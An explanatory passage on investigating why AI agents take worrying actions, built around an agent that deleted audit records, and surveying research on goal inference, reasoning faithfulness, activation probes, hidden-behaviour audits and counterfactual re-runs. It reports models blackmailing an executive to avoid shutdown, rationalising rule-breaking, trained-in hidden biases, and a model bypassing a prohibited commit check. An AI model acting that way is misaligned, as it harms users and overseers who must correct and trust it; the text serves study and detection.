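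A colleague accepts all of her likelihoods but thinks that agents like this one delete records on purpose in only 1 such case in 200. He lowers the prior for deliberate deletion to 0.005 and adds the difference to the prior for a side effect, raising it to 0.745. Multiplying the priors by the likelihoods now gives 0.0149 for a side effect, 0.025 for a mistake and 0.003 for deliberate deletion, so the posteriors are 0.35, 0.58 and 0.07.

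The engineer and her colleague agree on what the log contains but disagree about how common deliberate deletion is. There are no good figures to settle that, since METR's catalogue can't supply a rate. An investigator should therefore give results for a range of priors. Here the engineer and her colleague should both look more closely, because 0.43 and 0.07 are both above the 5% threshold from the earlier example, but they may disagree about withdrawing the model.

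The likelihoods also need checking. If agents often change permissions when they are denied access, the likelihood for a mistake might be 0.30 instead of 0.10. With the engineer's original priors, the probability of deliberate deletion would then be 0.25. She can measure this likelihood by putting protected caches on a test server and counting how often the agent changes their permissions.

More evidence can make up for a low prior. Suppose the agent also removed a tiny log file, which freed almost no space. If this is ten times as likely under deliberate deletion as under either of the other explanations, the colleague's probability of deliberate deletion would rise from 0.07 to 0.43. But this assumes the two actions are independent given the explanation. If a habit of tidying up everything led to both, multiplying their likelihoods would overstate the evidence for deliberate deletion.

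### Many goals fit the same actions

The engineer compared only the three explanations she had thought of, but inverse reinforcement learning does not start from such a list. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) defines the problem as recovering a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that acts optimally. A reward function scores each situation or action, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can.

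Ng and Russell began by describing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There are always many. For example, a reward function that gives every action a score of zero makes all policies equally good, so it fits whatever the agent does but can't be used to predict what the agent will do next.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every score, or adding the same amount to all of them, doesn't change the agent's preferences. In other cases, two rewards represent different goals but lead to the same actions on this server. An agent that values free space will delete the old builds, and so will one that values a low number in the disk report. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged, so a researcher can check whether the remaining ambiguity matters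 for a particular use. The engineer can predict what the agent will do on the same server tomorrow without separating the two goals, but she needs to separate them before giving it permission to edit the disk report.

Intermediate steps cause more ambiguity because many goals share them. In Baker and colleagues' example, a chef who sends a cook for two raw eggs may be planning a frittata or a soufflé. Similarly, much of what agents do, such as reading settings, freeing space and obtaining access, is useful for the assigned task and for almost any other goal. Some of the most alarming-looking actions, such as getting wider permissions, therefore reveal little about the agent's final goal.

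The most informative choices are those that would differ between the possible goals, such as whether the agent keeps deleting files after the disk has plenty of space. If the log contains no such choice, a longer log of the same kind won't help much.

### When an error can pass for a preference

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent acts optimally. An investigator who allows for errors has to infer both the agent's goal and how well the agent pursues it. If an agent deletes the audit folder, that may have been its goal, or it may have made a mistake while pursuing a different one.

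Armstrong and Mindermann show how serious this problem is. They describe an agent by a reward, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π, where p(R) = π. For any reward at all, there is some planner that produces the observed policy. All of the following pairs fit a single log from the build server:

| How the agent plans | What it wants | What this implies |
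|---|---|---|
| Fairly well, with some errors | Free space | It did the job, perhaps carelessly |
| It does the same thing whatever it wants | Nothing | No action reveals a preference |
| It always takes the action with the most immediate reward | To do exactly what it did | It made no errors |
| It always takes the action with the least immediate reward | To avoid exactly what it did | Every action was an error |
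| The reverse of "fairly well, with some errors" | A full disk | It was working against its own goal |

Almost everyone would choose the top row, and it is natural to think that this is because it is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out a complete description of something. Their argument has four steps:

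1. Anyone who knows the planner and the reward can work out the policy. So a pair that fits the policy can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short program can build each of the three middle rows directly from the policy. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. The bottom row comes from the top one by reversing both the planner and the reward. This takes very little extra code, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent that wants free space from one that wants a full disk.
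4. The top row has to specify which actions were errors and how large the errors were. This probably takes a lot of information that isn't in the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first three steps only for "reasonable" programming languages, because someone could design a strange language in which the top row has the shortest description. They don't prove the fourth step, but they support it by pointing out that human biases are complicated, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate human errors from human wishes.

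They wrote about humans, but the first three steps also apply to a language model agent. The fourth is less certain, because a language model's errors may be simpler than a person's, or just different. Simpler errors would hardly help the engineer, though, because even if the top row were simple, the bottom row would be about equally simple.

Watching the agent in more situations helps a great deal once the investigator has assumed something about how the agent errs. Without such an assumption, each pair can predict the same behaviour everywhere. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents whose choices include a particular kind of randomness, closely related to the softmax rule. They show how to recover the reward after observing the agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different levels of concern for the future. On the build server, the engineer could put the audit folder on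 a separate disk with plenty of room. An agent that wants space on the full disk should then leave the folder alone, if it notices which disk the folder is on.

People have the same problem when they judge one another's goals, yet they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others probably want and which errors are plausible, and that observation alone can't supply them. For a language model agent, an investigator might assume that it usually avoids pointless calls, usually believes what its tools report, and doesn't systematically work against its own goal. She should state these assumptions in her findings, because someone who rejects them could draw a different conclusion from the same log.

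### Abilities that agents don't use

The engineer can test some of her assumptions about errors separately. For example, she could show the agent 50 folder listings and ask which are caches. Even if it gets all 50 right, it could still have mistaken the audit folder for a cache, because an agent that can tell the difference when asked may not check during a clean-up.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how fully models use their abilities to reach a goal. They compare a model's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of the skills it showed on smaller tasks:

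GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its skills − random performance)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its skills, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose towers of randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, the model could average 17 cm by fully using its measuring skill, and it actually averages 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model with poor skills can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

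The tests used a simulated set of three, four or five blocks. In one task, models had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading was off by a random amount, typically about 10% of the block's height, so repeated measurements gave a better estimate. In another task, they had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Some versions occasionally replaced a model's action with a random one or interrupted the model with a passage from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks.

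Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, went ahead without them and built a worse tower than it could have. The larger task's longer text did not explain the drop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to making full use of their skills. On one building task, both scored very high for use of their skills although neither did the task perfectly, so a poor result does not always mean a model made little effort.

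Given these findings, an agent's knowledge of what an audit folder is provides weaker evidence that it knew what it was deleting, and a bad outcome is weaker evidence that it had a goal other than freeing space. An agent trying to free space might delete 214 folders without looking inside any of them, just as Gemini went ahead with one measurement per block.

Everitt and colleagues measured only how strongly the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Training may also have taught the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early may be doing well by those standards. The researchers left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because these often invented the environment's responses. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and more recent agents may check more carefully, so the engineer would have to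 test the one she uses.

### A key with no door

A model can also behave as though it has a goal that nobody gave it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, on moving through grids to a goal square. The model could see the whole grid and moved one square at a time. It made more wrong moves on grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

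The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The model picked up that key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

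An observer using inverse planning might infer from the wrong moves that the model wanted keys. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt did not always override this association. That would explain why the model usually ignored the key and only sometimes moved toward it. Similarly, an agent trained on many clean-up scripts might delete a folder because its name resembles those of folders people usually delete, without wanting anything the deletion achieves.

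Arghal and colleagues also asked whether the model's wrong moves made sense given what it believed about the grid. To estimate those beliefs, they trained probes, small programs that extract information from the model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, the best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the probe's reconstructed grid. On average, about 58% of the model's wrong moves on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one.

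This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid and not from a different goal. But the evidence has weaknesses. On an open square, two of the four directions often lead toward the goal, so a move that is wrong on the real grid could easily be right by chance on a slightly different map. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed one did. When the researchers altered the internal activity in single layers at some of the places where they had read the map, the moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, so they haven't shown that the map they decoded is the one the model uses.

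The probes' accuracy also depended on when the researchers applied them. After the model had reasoned, the map probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, but another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. An investigator who examined the model only just before a deletion might find the planned command but little about the beliefs behind it.

### Goals over a long run

Over a long run, an agent's goal may seem to change, or the agent may keep doing the same thing because of its earlier actions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using four models from 2024 as portfolio managers in a simulated stock market. One group of stocks made high profits and the other had low emissions, so no single purchase could serve both goals. The researchers gave each model one goal and measured how far its investments moved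 away from it. If a model put 80% of its money into stocks that matched its goal under normal conditions and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

One experiment assigned models one of two goals, maximising profit or minimising emissions, and gave them news articles and emails that argued for the other goal without ever telling them to change. All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the assigned goal, with scores between 0.51 and 0.93 for the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the emissions goal. The drift almost disappeared when the prompt instructed the model to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other.

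The strong wording worked less well when the models had to switch goals. Arike and colleagues told them first to make profits as a step toward reducing emissions, and then to switch to low-emission stocks. In 240 runs, including some with added pressure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, although in the hardest setting it failed to sell many of those it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Models generally found it easier to stop buying the wrong stocks than to sell the ones they had.

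To find out why, the researchers changed what the models had in front of them at the switch:

- They replaced the profit-making rounds with one message of the same length that repeated a single piece of text. Most of the drift disappeared, so the distance from the original instruction was probably not the main cause.
- They replaced the models' own past replies with meaningless text. The models that had drifted most before also tended to copy this text most. Most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues treat them as suggestive.
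- They kept the portfolio but erased the history. Drift no longer increased with the length of the profit-making phase, so a more complicated portfolio did not explain it.

These results suggest the models were partly continuing the pattern of their own earlier actions. Someone who saw only the last few trades might reasonably infer that GPT-4o mini's goal was profit. Similarly, an agent that has deleted 200 folders in a row might delete the next one partly because it deleted the others. The engineer could test this by copying the server just before the deletion and giving the agent the same instruction with an empty history.

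### One goal, the prompt's goal or a bundle of habits

So far, the engineer has asked what the agent wanted on one night. To predict what the same model will do elsewhere, she also needs to know where the goal came from. It may have a stable goal that it brings to every task. It may adopt whatever goal the prompt gives it. Or it may have a collection of habits that different situations set off, with no single goal behind them. If it deleted the audit folder, these views lead to different predictions:

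| View | On an unrelated task | If the prompt says to keep all records | If the history is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stable goal of removing records | Removes records when it gets the chance | May still try to remove them | Still tries to remove them |
| A goal set by the prompt | Takes no special interest in records | Keeps them | Behaves much the same |
| A bundle of habits | Deletes things that resemble what it has deleted before | Usually keeps them, but sometimes slips | May behave differently |

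The effect of strong wording in the stock market experiment supports the view that prompts set goals, as does the fact that models drifted toward lower emissions as well as toward higher profit. The useless keys and the influence of past replies are easier to explain as habits. Everitt and colleagues found that the models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests a stable trait, but that trait is how much effort a model puts into its goal rather than which goal it has.

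Training may also leave a model with lasting preferences that are too broad to count as a single goal. While designing their experiments, Arike and colleagues noticed that emails worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty than when they bluntly demanded a change. One such email might say that higher profits would help pension funds. The researchers did not measure the difference, but it suggests that the models' training still affected them after the prompt had given them another goal.

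These models seem better described as pursuing the prompt's goal with uneven effort and interference from habits than as having a single stable goal. But each of the three studies gave the model a goal and measured how well it kept to it. None was designed to find hidden goals. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with a different goal could behave as intended whenever that served its purposes. In ordinary runs, such a system would be hard to distinguish from one that simply followed its prompt. The studies also used older or fairly small models in simple environments, so they are weak evidence about today's most capable agents.

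The engineer asked the agent to free some space and didn't mention audit records. If the agent deleted them on purpose, the goal in the prompt doesn't explain why. The reason could be a lasting preference from training, or something specific to that run, such as an earlier error that the agent wanted to hide. Her 0.05 prior for deliberate deletion covers both. A lasting preference should show up on other servers whose agents use the same model, while a reason specific to that run may never recur.

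## Stated reasoning and internal activations as evidence

So far the engineer has relied on what the agent did and what its tools returned, but the log also contains the agent's reasoning text. Just before the deletion, the agent wrote, "These can all be regenerated." If it believed that about every folder it deleted, including the audit folder, it probably mistook the records for a cache. But this helps the engineer only if the sentence is related to why the agent acted.

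### What the reasoning adds to the log

A chain of thought can suggest a motive that nobody had thought to test. If the agent had written, forty calls earlier, that it had broken last week's build and that the audit records would show this, the engineer would have a fourth explanation to add to her three.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that candidate motives are fairly easy to generate without reading a model's internals. They took four published cases in which a tool for reading internals had revealed the cause of a model's odd behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two language models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, each model named the right cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of tries. Choosing between the candidates is harder. Guessing would also be much harder for a motive that depends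 on an event forty calls earlier than for the quirks in these cases, such as answering an English prompt in Russian.

Reasoning text is also evidence of what the agent knew, because it shows how the agent interpreted its tool results. If the agent wrote "the audit folder holds last month's access records" and then deleted the folder, the engineer can almost rule out the cache explanation. She can trust this evidence more than a stated motive, because an agent can state any motive but is unlikely to describe a folder's contents correctly without having learned about them.

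The absence of a consideration from a model's stated reasoning is much weaker evidence than its presence. One prompt in Karvonen and colleagues' collection asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 responses, the model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson. In 27 of the 30, its reasoning did not discuss how to portray him. When an invented name replaced Wilson's, the peace-seeking description appeared in only 3 of 30 responses. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had shaped its answer without appearing in its reasoning.

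### Reasons that do no work

The same model also gave reasons that turned out to have little effect on its choices. Asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and it said in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When Karvonen and colleagues moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, although the show was as famous as before.

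*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested stated reasons in a blackmail scenario. An AI model that handles a company's email learns that an executive will wipe it at five o'clock and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. In the reasoning that leads to the threat, they may write sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," which appears to state their motive.

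To find out whether it was, the researchers used resampling:

1. Take a run that ended in blackmail and cut the reasoning off just before the sentence in question.
2. Let the model continue from that point 100 times, and keep the continuations in which it writes something different in place of the sentence.
3. Compare how those runs end with how runs end when the sentence stays in.

The outcome of each run falls into one of six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. The sentence's importance is the difference between the two sets of outcomes:

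importance = D_KL(outcomes without the sentence ‖ outcomes with it)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If there were only two outcomes, and the blackmail rate was 50% with the sentence and 53% without it, the divergence would be about 0.002.

When a sentence is removed from a model's reasoning, the model may make the same point two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept removing similar sentences until none came back, and counted the removals needed. They applied this method to 20 blackmail runs from each of four open models. Sentences about self-preservation took the fewest removals, roughly one to four, and their absence hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing the executive to make clear that his affair would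 come out, had larger effects.

This is good evidence that the sentences had little effect. It is weaker evidence about the motive, because deleting a sentence about survival leaves the emails about the shutdown in the prompt, and a model could respond to those without saying so. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. The result also depends on the repeated removals, since all the categories looked about equally important when the researchers removed each sentence only once. The four models are from 2025, so the finding may not apply to the much newer models that Anthropic (2026) tested for similar misbehaviour in simulations.

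The engineer could test the agent's remark about the broken build by resampling what the agent does with and without it. If the agent deletes the audit folder in 61 of 100 continuations with the remark and 58 of 100 without it, she should stop treating the remark as an explanation for the deletion. If the numbers were 61 and 15, she would have found that the remark made deletion much more likely.

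But she shouldn't write the replacement sentence herself. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the effects were mostly close to zero, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A handwritten edit that changes nothing may therefore only show that the model didn't use it.

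### Confusion or rationalisation

Suppose the agent wrote, just before deleting the audit folder, that the folder was a cache. Researchers disagree about how much such a statement should count in the agent's favour.

Some researchers think that investigators are too quick to see bad intentions. *Model Incrimination* points out that confusion can produce the same worrying action as malice, so the action alone can't establish misalignment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* supports this view with two studies. Hopman and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1 in the blackmail scenario, and the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18% when they removed an instruction to analyse its situation and what that implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often misbehaved in tests because it took the environment for a puzzle.

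Karvonen and colleagues found one case in which a model invented a file name for a tool call, which looks like fabrication. The cause was an instruction to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. The required format had apparently prevented it from saying so.

These cases show that ordinary features of a prompt can produce behaviour that looks sinister. But the 18% of runs in which Claude still chose blackmail also need an explanation, and the missing instruction may have drawn out a motive the model already had. An investigator who tries enough edits will also probably find one that stops the bad behaviour, and she can then call whatever she removed a source of confusion, even if it wasn't.

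Other researchers argue that models rationalize behavior they learned in training. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, on five tasks. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, and in the others for a fixed preference, such as always recommending the riskier option. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite. The longer they had trained the model, the more often it broke the principles and the more it wrote reasoning that distorted them to justify its response. In one run, it justified writing a racist essay by claiming that the essay would make people angry and so help fight racism.

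Such reasoning can fool a reader. Howe and Carroll had an untrained copy of the same small model check whether each answer followed the principles. The copy correctly rejected some answers when it saw only the answer and the principles, but approved them after also reading the reasoning. The number of these cases grew with training. A more capable checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled in at most 2 of about 60 cases. A good reader can therefore often spot this rationalisation, at least when the model writing it is much weaker.

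Howe and Carroll created the conflict deliberately. In four of the five tasks, they asked the model for its preferred answer before it went through the principles, which encourages justification after the fact. When they told the model simply to follow the principles, rationalising still usually increased, but less steadily. They also point out that the text may accurately record the model's reasoning and still mislead an investigator, because the model was reasoning toward a fixed conclusion.

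Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked in models' internal activity for signs that a conclusion was fixed before the reasoning began. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion, and checked whether the model would have answered differently without it. They kept only runs in which the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Probes that read the models' internal activity before any reasoning could partly predict the hint's influence, about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small language model that read the whole chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

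A model that never mentions a hint may still be working the problem out in its stated reasoning. Macar and colleagues took reasoning from runs in which the model was given a hint but didn't mention it, and pasted longer and longer pieces of it into prompts without the hint. Over 40 questions, the share of answers that matched the hint usually rose gradually and rarely jumped at any one sentence. With the hint, the model also wrote "Wait", a common sign that it is about to reconsider, 30% less often. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the model works through the problem but the hint biases many small choices along the way. If they are right, an investigator may find no lie in the transcript even though the hint influenced the answer.

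To settle the dispute, the engineer needs to estimate how often an agent deleting the records on purpose would call the folder a cache, compared with a mistaken agent. After the permission change, the odds of a mistake against deliberate deletion were 5 to 6. If a deliberate agent would write the line about the cache a twentieth as often as a mistaken one, the line moves the odds to about 17 to 1 in favour of a mistake. If a deliberate agent would write it half as often, the odds are less than 2 to 1.

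Nobody has measured that number for agents at work, and it probably varies with the model and how its developer trained it. There is real evidence for both rationalisation and confusion, but most of the evidence for rationalisation comes from small models with planted hints or deliberately opposed training, and much of the evidence for confusion comes from staged scenarios. It seems safest to give the line about the cache modest weight unless something outside the text supports it, such as a misleading folder name or the agent stopping when it learned what the folder held. Rerunning the agent with a different prompt or server can provide such support.

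### Reading the activations

If the text might mislead, an investigator can try using probes to examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each word or part of a word. Each probe can be used to answer only one question, and it must first be trained on examples where the answer is known. Mirtaheri and Belkin had thousands of hinted questions for this, but the engineer has no collection of agents known to have wanted their audit records gone.

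Other tools don't need a question fixed in advance:

- A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into a limited number of active features, each with a label such as "AI regulation".
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations in ordinary words.
- An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these tools help to explain behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, and a second model looks for unexpected behaviour. An investigator agent then edits the prompt, usually in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b",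 the error appeared in one of 30.

The researchers turned such results into claims of the form "this edit would change the behaviour". A claim counted as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. A language model then judged how likely each claim was to be true. It saw only the transcript in one condition, and in the others it could also consult one of the three tools up to five times.

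The scores below cover 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
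| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B. The tools still added nothing when Qwen3-8B's reasoning was switched on. In that case the predictor scored 0.87 from the transcript alone, probably because it could read the reasoning.

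The output of a natural-language autoencoder can mislead a predictor. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool with the channel "xqc", which belongs to a famous streamer. It had copied "xqc" from the default value for a different tool in the same prompt, and a predictor that read only the transcript noticed the copying. The predictor that used the autoencoder's output instead concluded that Gemma had thought of a famous streamer, because the output was full of references to them.

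The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. Among 479 claims where the edit affected the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for 3.

The test has limits. The predictors could read activations but not change them, since changing them would come close to running the experiment itself. Most of the prompts came from ordinary chats, and only about 9% involved tools or special instructions. The behaviours were mostly simple mistakes or odd choices whose causes a prompt edit could isolate. Developers tend to use the tools on harder questions about what a model believed. Karvonen and colleagues cite a claim from Anthropic's reports on its own models that a model regarded getting around a permission as legitimate. They observe that this is reassuring only if the model would have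 left the permission alone had it not thought so, which is again a claim about what would have happened. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive.

Asking the agent afterwards is no better. Karvonen and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own behaviour didn't help other models predict the effects of edits. After the models were trained on CHIVE's findings, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The researchers also trained models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour, but a different model given the same training predicted those effects just as well. They found no sign that a model had inside knowledge of its own reasons.

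### Hidden behaviours

Activation-reading tools have done better at finding a disposition that someone has trained into a model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test this kind of detection. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

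Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools for an investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, with 16 runs per model for each set. In each run, the agent questioned the model and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best set of tools. In that set, a helper model wrote many varied openings for documents, and the target model continued them, often revealing what it had learned in training.

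Tools that read or altered activations did less well, and their results depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. In one of the better cases, the agent discovered a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 without it. With the helper model's document openings, however, it found the bias in 15 of 16.

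The agent often failed to use helpful evidence. In two-thirds of the runs where it had to write its own document openings, it never tried the tool. In other runs it followed false leads, or saw a relevant clue but failed to infer the right answer from it. A more capable investigator might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that such narrow training may leave clearer traces than a disposition that develops gradually in ordinary training, and that their main results come from a single base model.

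The difference from CHIVE makes sense. Repeated references to AI regulation in a model's activations stand out when nobody has mentioned the subject, but when the cause of an action is already in the prompt, a description of the activations mostly repeats what the investigator can read there. The engineer therefore has more reason to try these tools if she suspects a lasting preference for removing records than if she suspects something specific to that night. Even then, she should probably first give the model many varied chances to show the preference.

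### How readable reasoning is in 2026

The chain of thought has faults but is still the easiest of these sources to use, though it may be getting worse as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still relies on reasoning text, and it now checks all outside use of Astra with tools for signs of misaligned behaviour. It also says that developers need ways to audit models that go beyond the chain of thought.

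Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without producing text. Fortune (2026) reports that this design alarmed several safety experts, less because of Astra itself than because other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

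Resampling is already difficult for anyone outside the developer, because it requires the model's raw reasoning and a way to restart the model from the middle of it. If the provider returns only a summary, the engineer can read that the agent "considered which folders were safe to delete", but she can't remove a sentence and see what happens. She would have to ask the provider to do that, or work with the parts of the run she controls: the prompt, the tools and the server.

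## Re-running an incident under changed conditions

Even if the provider won't let the engineer edit the agent's reasoning, she can restore the server to its state that evening, change one thing and give the agent the same job again. Counterfactual re-runs like this are the main method of model forensics, which investigates why a model took a worrying action.

### From an explanation to a prediction

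There are still three possible explanations for the missing audit folder. The agent may have known what the folder held and deleted it to free the 40 GB, mistaken it for a cache, or wanted to get rid of the records. The engineer looks for changes to the server for which these explanations predict different behavior. For comparison, she also runs the agent 100 times on the unchanged server. Suppose it deletes the folder in 60 of those runs.

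| What she changes | If it wanted the space | If it took the folder for a cache | If it wanted the records gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The folder listing says "access records" | Deletes about as often | Deletes much less often | Deletes about as often |
| The folder shrinks from 40 GB to 40 MB | Deletes much less often | Deletes less often | Deletes about as often |
| The folder holds 40 GB of visibly blank records | Deletes about as often | Deletes about as often | Deletes much less often |
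| After deleting, it sees what the folder held and can restore it | Leaves it deleted | Restores it | Leaves it deleted |

She tries the label, and deletions fall from 60 in 100 runs to 12. She would expect this from an agent that had mistaken the folder for a cache. But the label also suggests that somebody values the records, and an agent that only wanted the space might spare the folder for that reason. To avoid this problem, she puts the listing back as it was, lets the agent delete the folder, and then shows it what the folder held. Nothing differs from the original night until after the deletion. In most of these runs the agent restores the folder.

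After the permission change, her probabilities were 0.20 for a side effect, 0.36 for a mistake and 0.43 for deliberate deletion. Suppose she gives the label result a probability of 0.2 under a side effect, 0.8 under a mistake and 0.1 under deliberate deletion, and the restore result 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1:

| Explanation | Before the re-runs | After the label test | After the restore test |
|---|---|---|---|
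| Side effect | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mistake | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Deliberate | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

She can multiply the two results only if the tests would go wrong for different reasons. An agent that wanted the records gone, but suspected in both tests that somebody was watching, would spare the labelled folder and restore the deleted one. Both results would then look innocent for the same reason, and she would have far less evidence than the table implies.

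### A model that didn't want to fix the errors

*Model Incrimination*, by Kroiz, Singh, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (also titled *Model Forensics*), uses a two-step protocol. The investigator reads the model's chain of thought to collect possible explanations, then tests them, mostly by changing the environment. The researchers applied the protocol to six simulated environments in which models do something worrying. Because nobody knows for certain why a model acted as it did, they accepted an explanation only when independent experiments supported it.

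The choice of environment matters as much as the protocol. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, which makes the general case for this work, recommends scenarios where the prompt doesn't push the model toward the bad action, the user's wishes are clear, and the task can be finished honestly. When a task is impossible, cheating may be the model's only remaining option, so it reveals little about the model's goals.

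The most detailed case concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers gave it a small programming job that began with installing a check to block any commit containing type errors, which are places where the code uses the wrong kind of data. A commit saves a change to the project's history. The model then had to add a marker file and commit it. The project was already full of type errors, so the new check blocked the model's own commit. The model could either fix all the errors or bypass the check, but the prompt prohibited bypassing it. The model bypassed it anyway in 13% of runs.

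In its reasoning, the model often wrote that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, which suggested a motive. It also sometimes claimed that its approach was more proper than the user's. The researchers considered whether the model was avoiding effort or had misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone.

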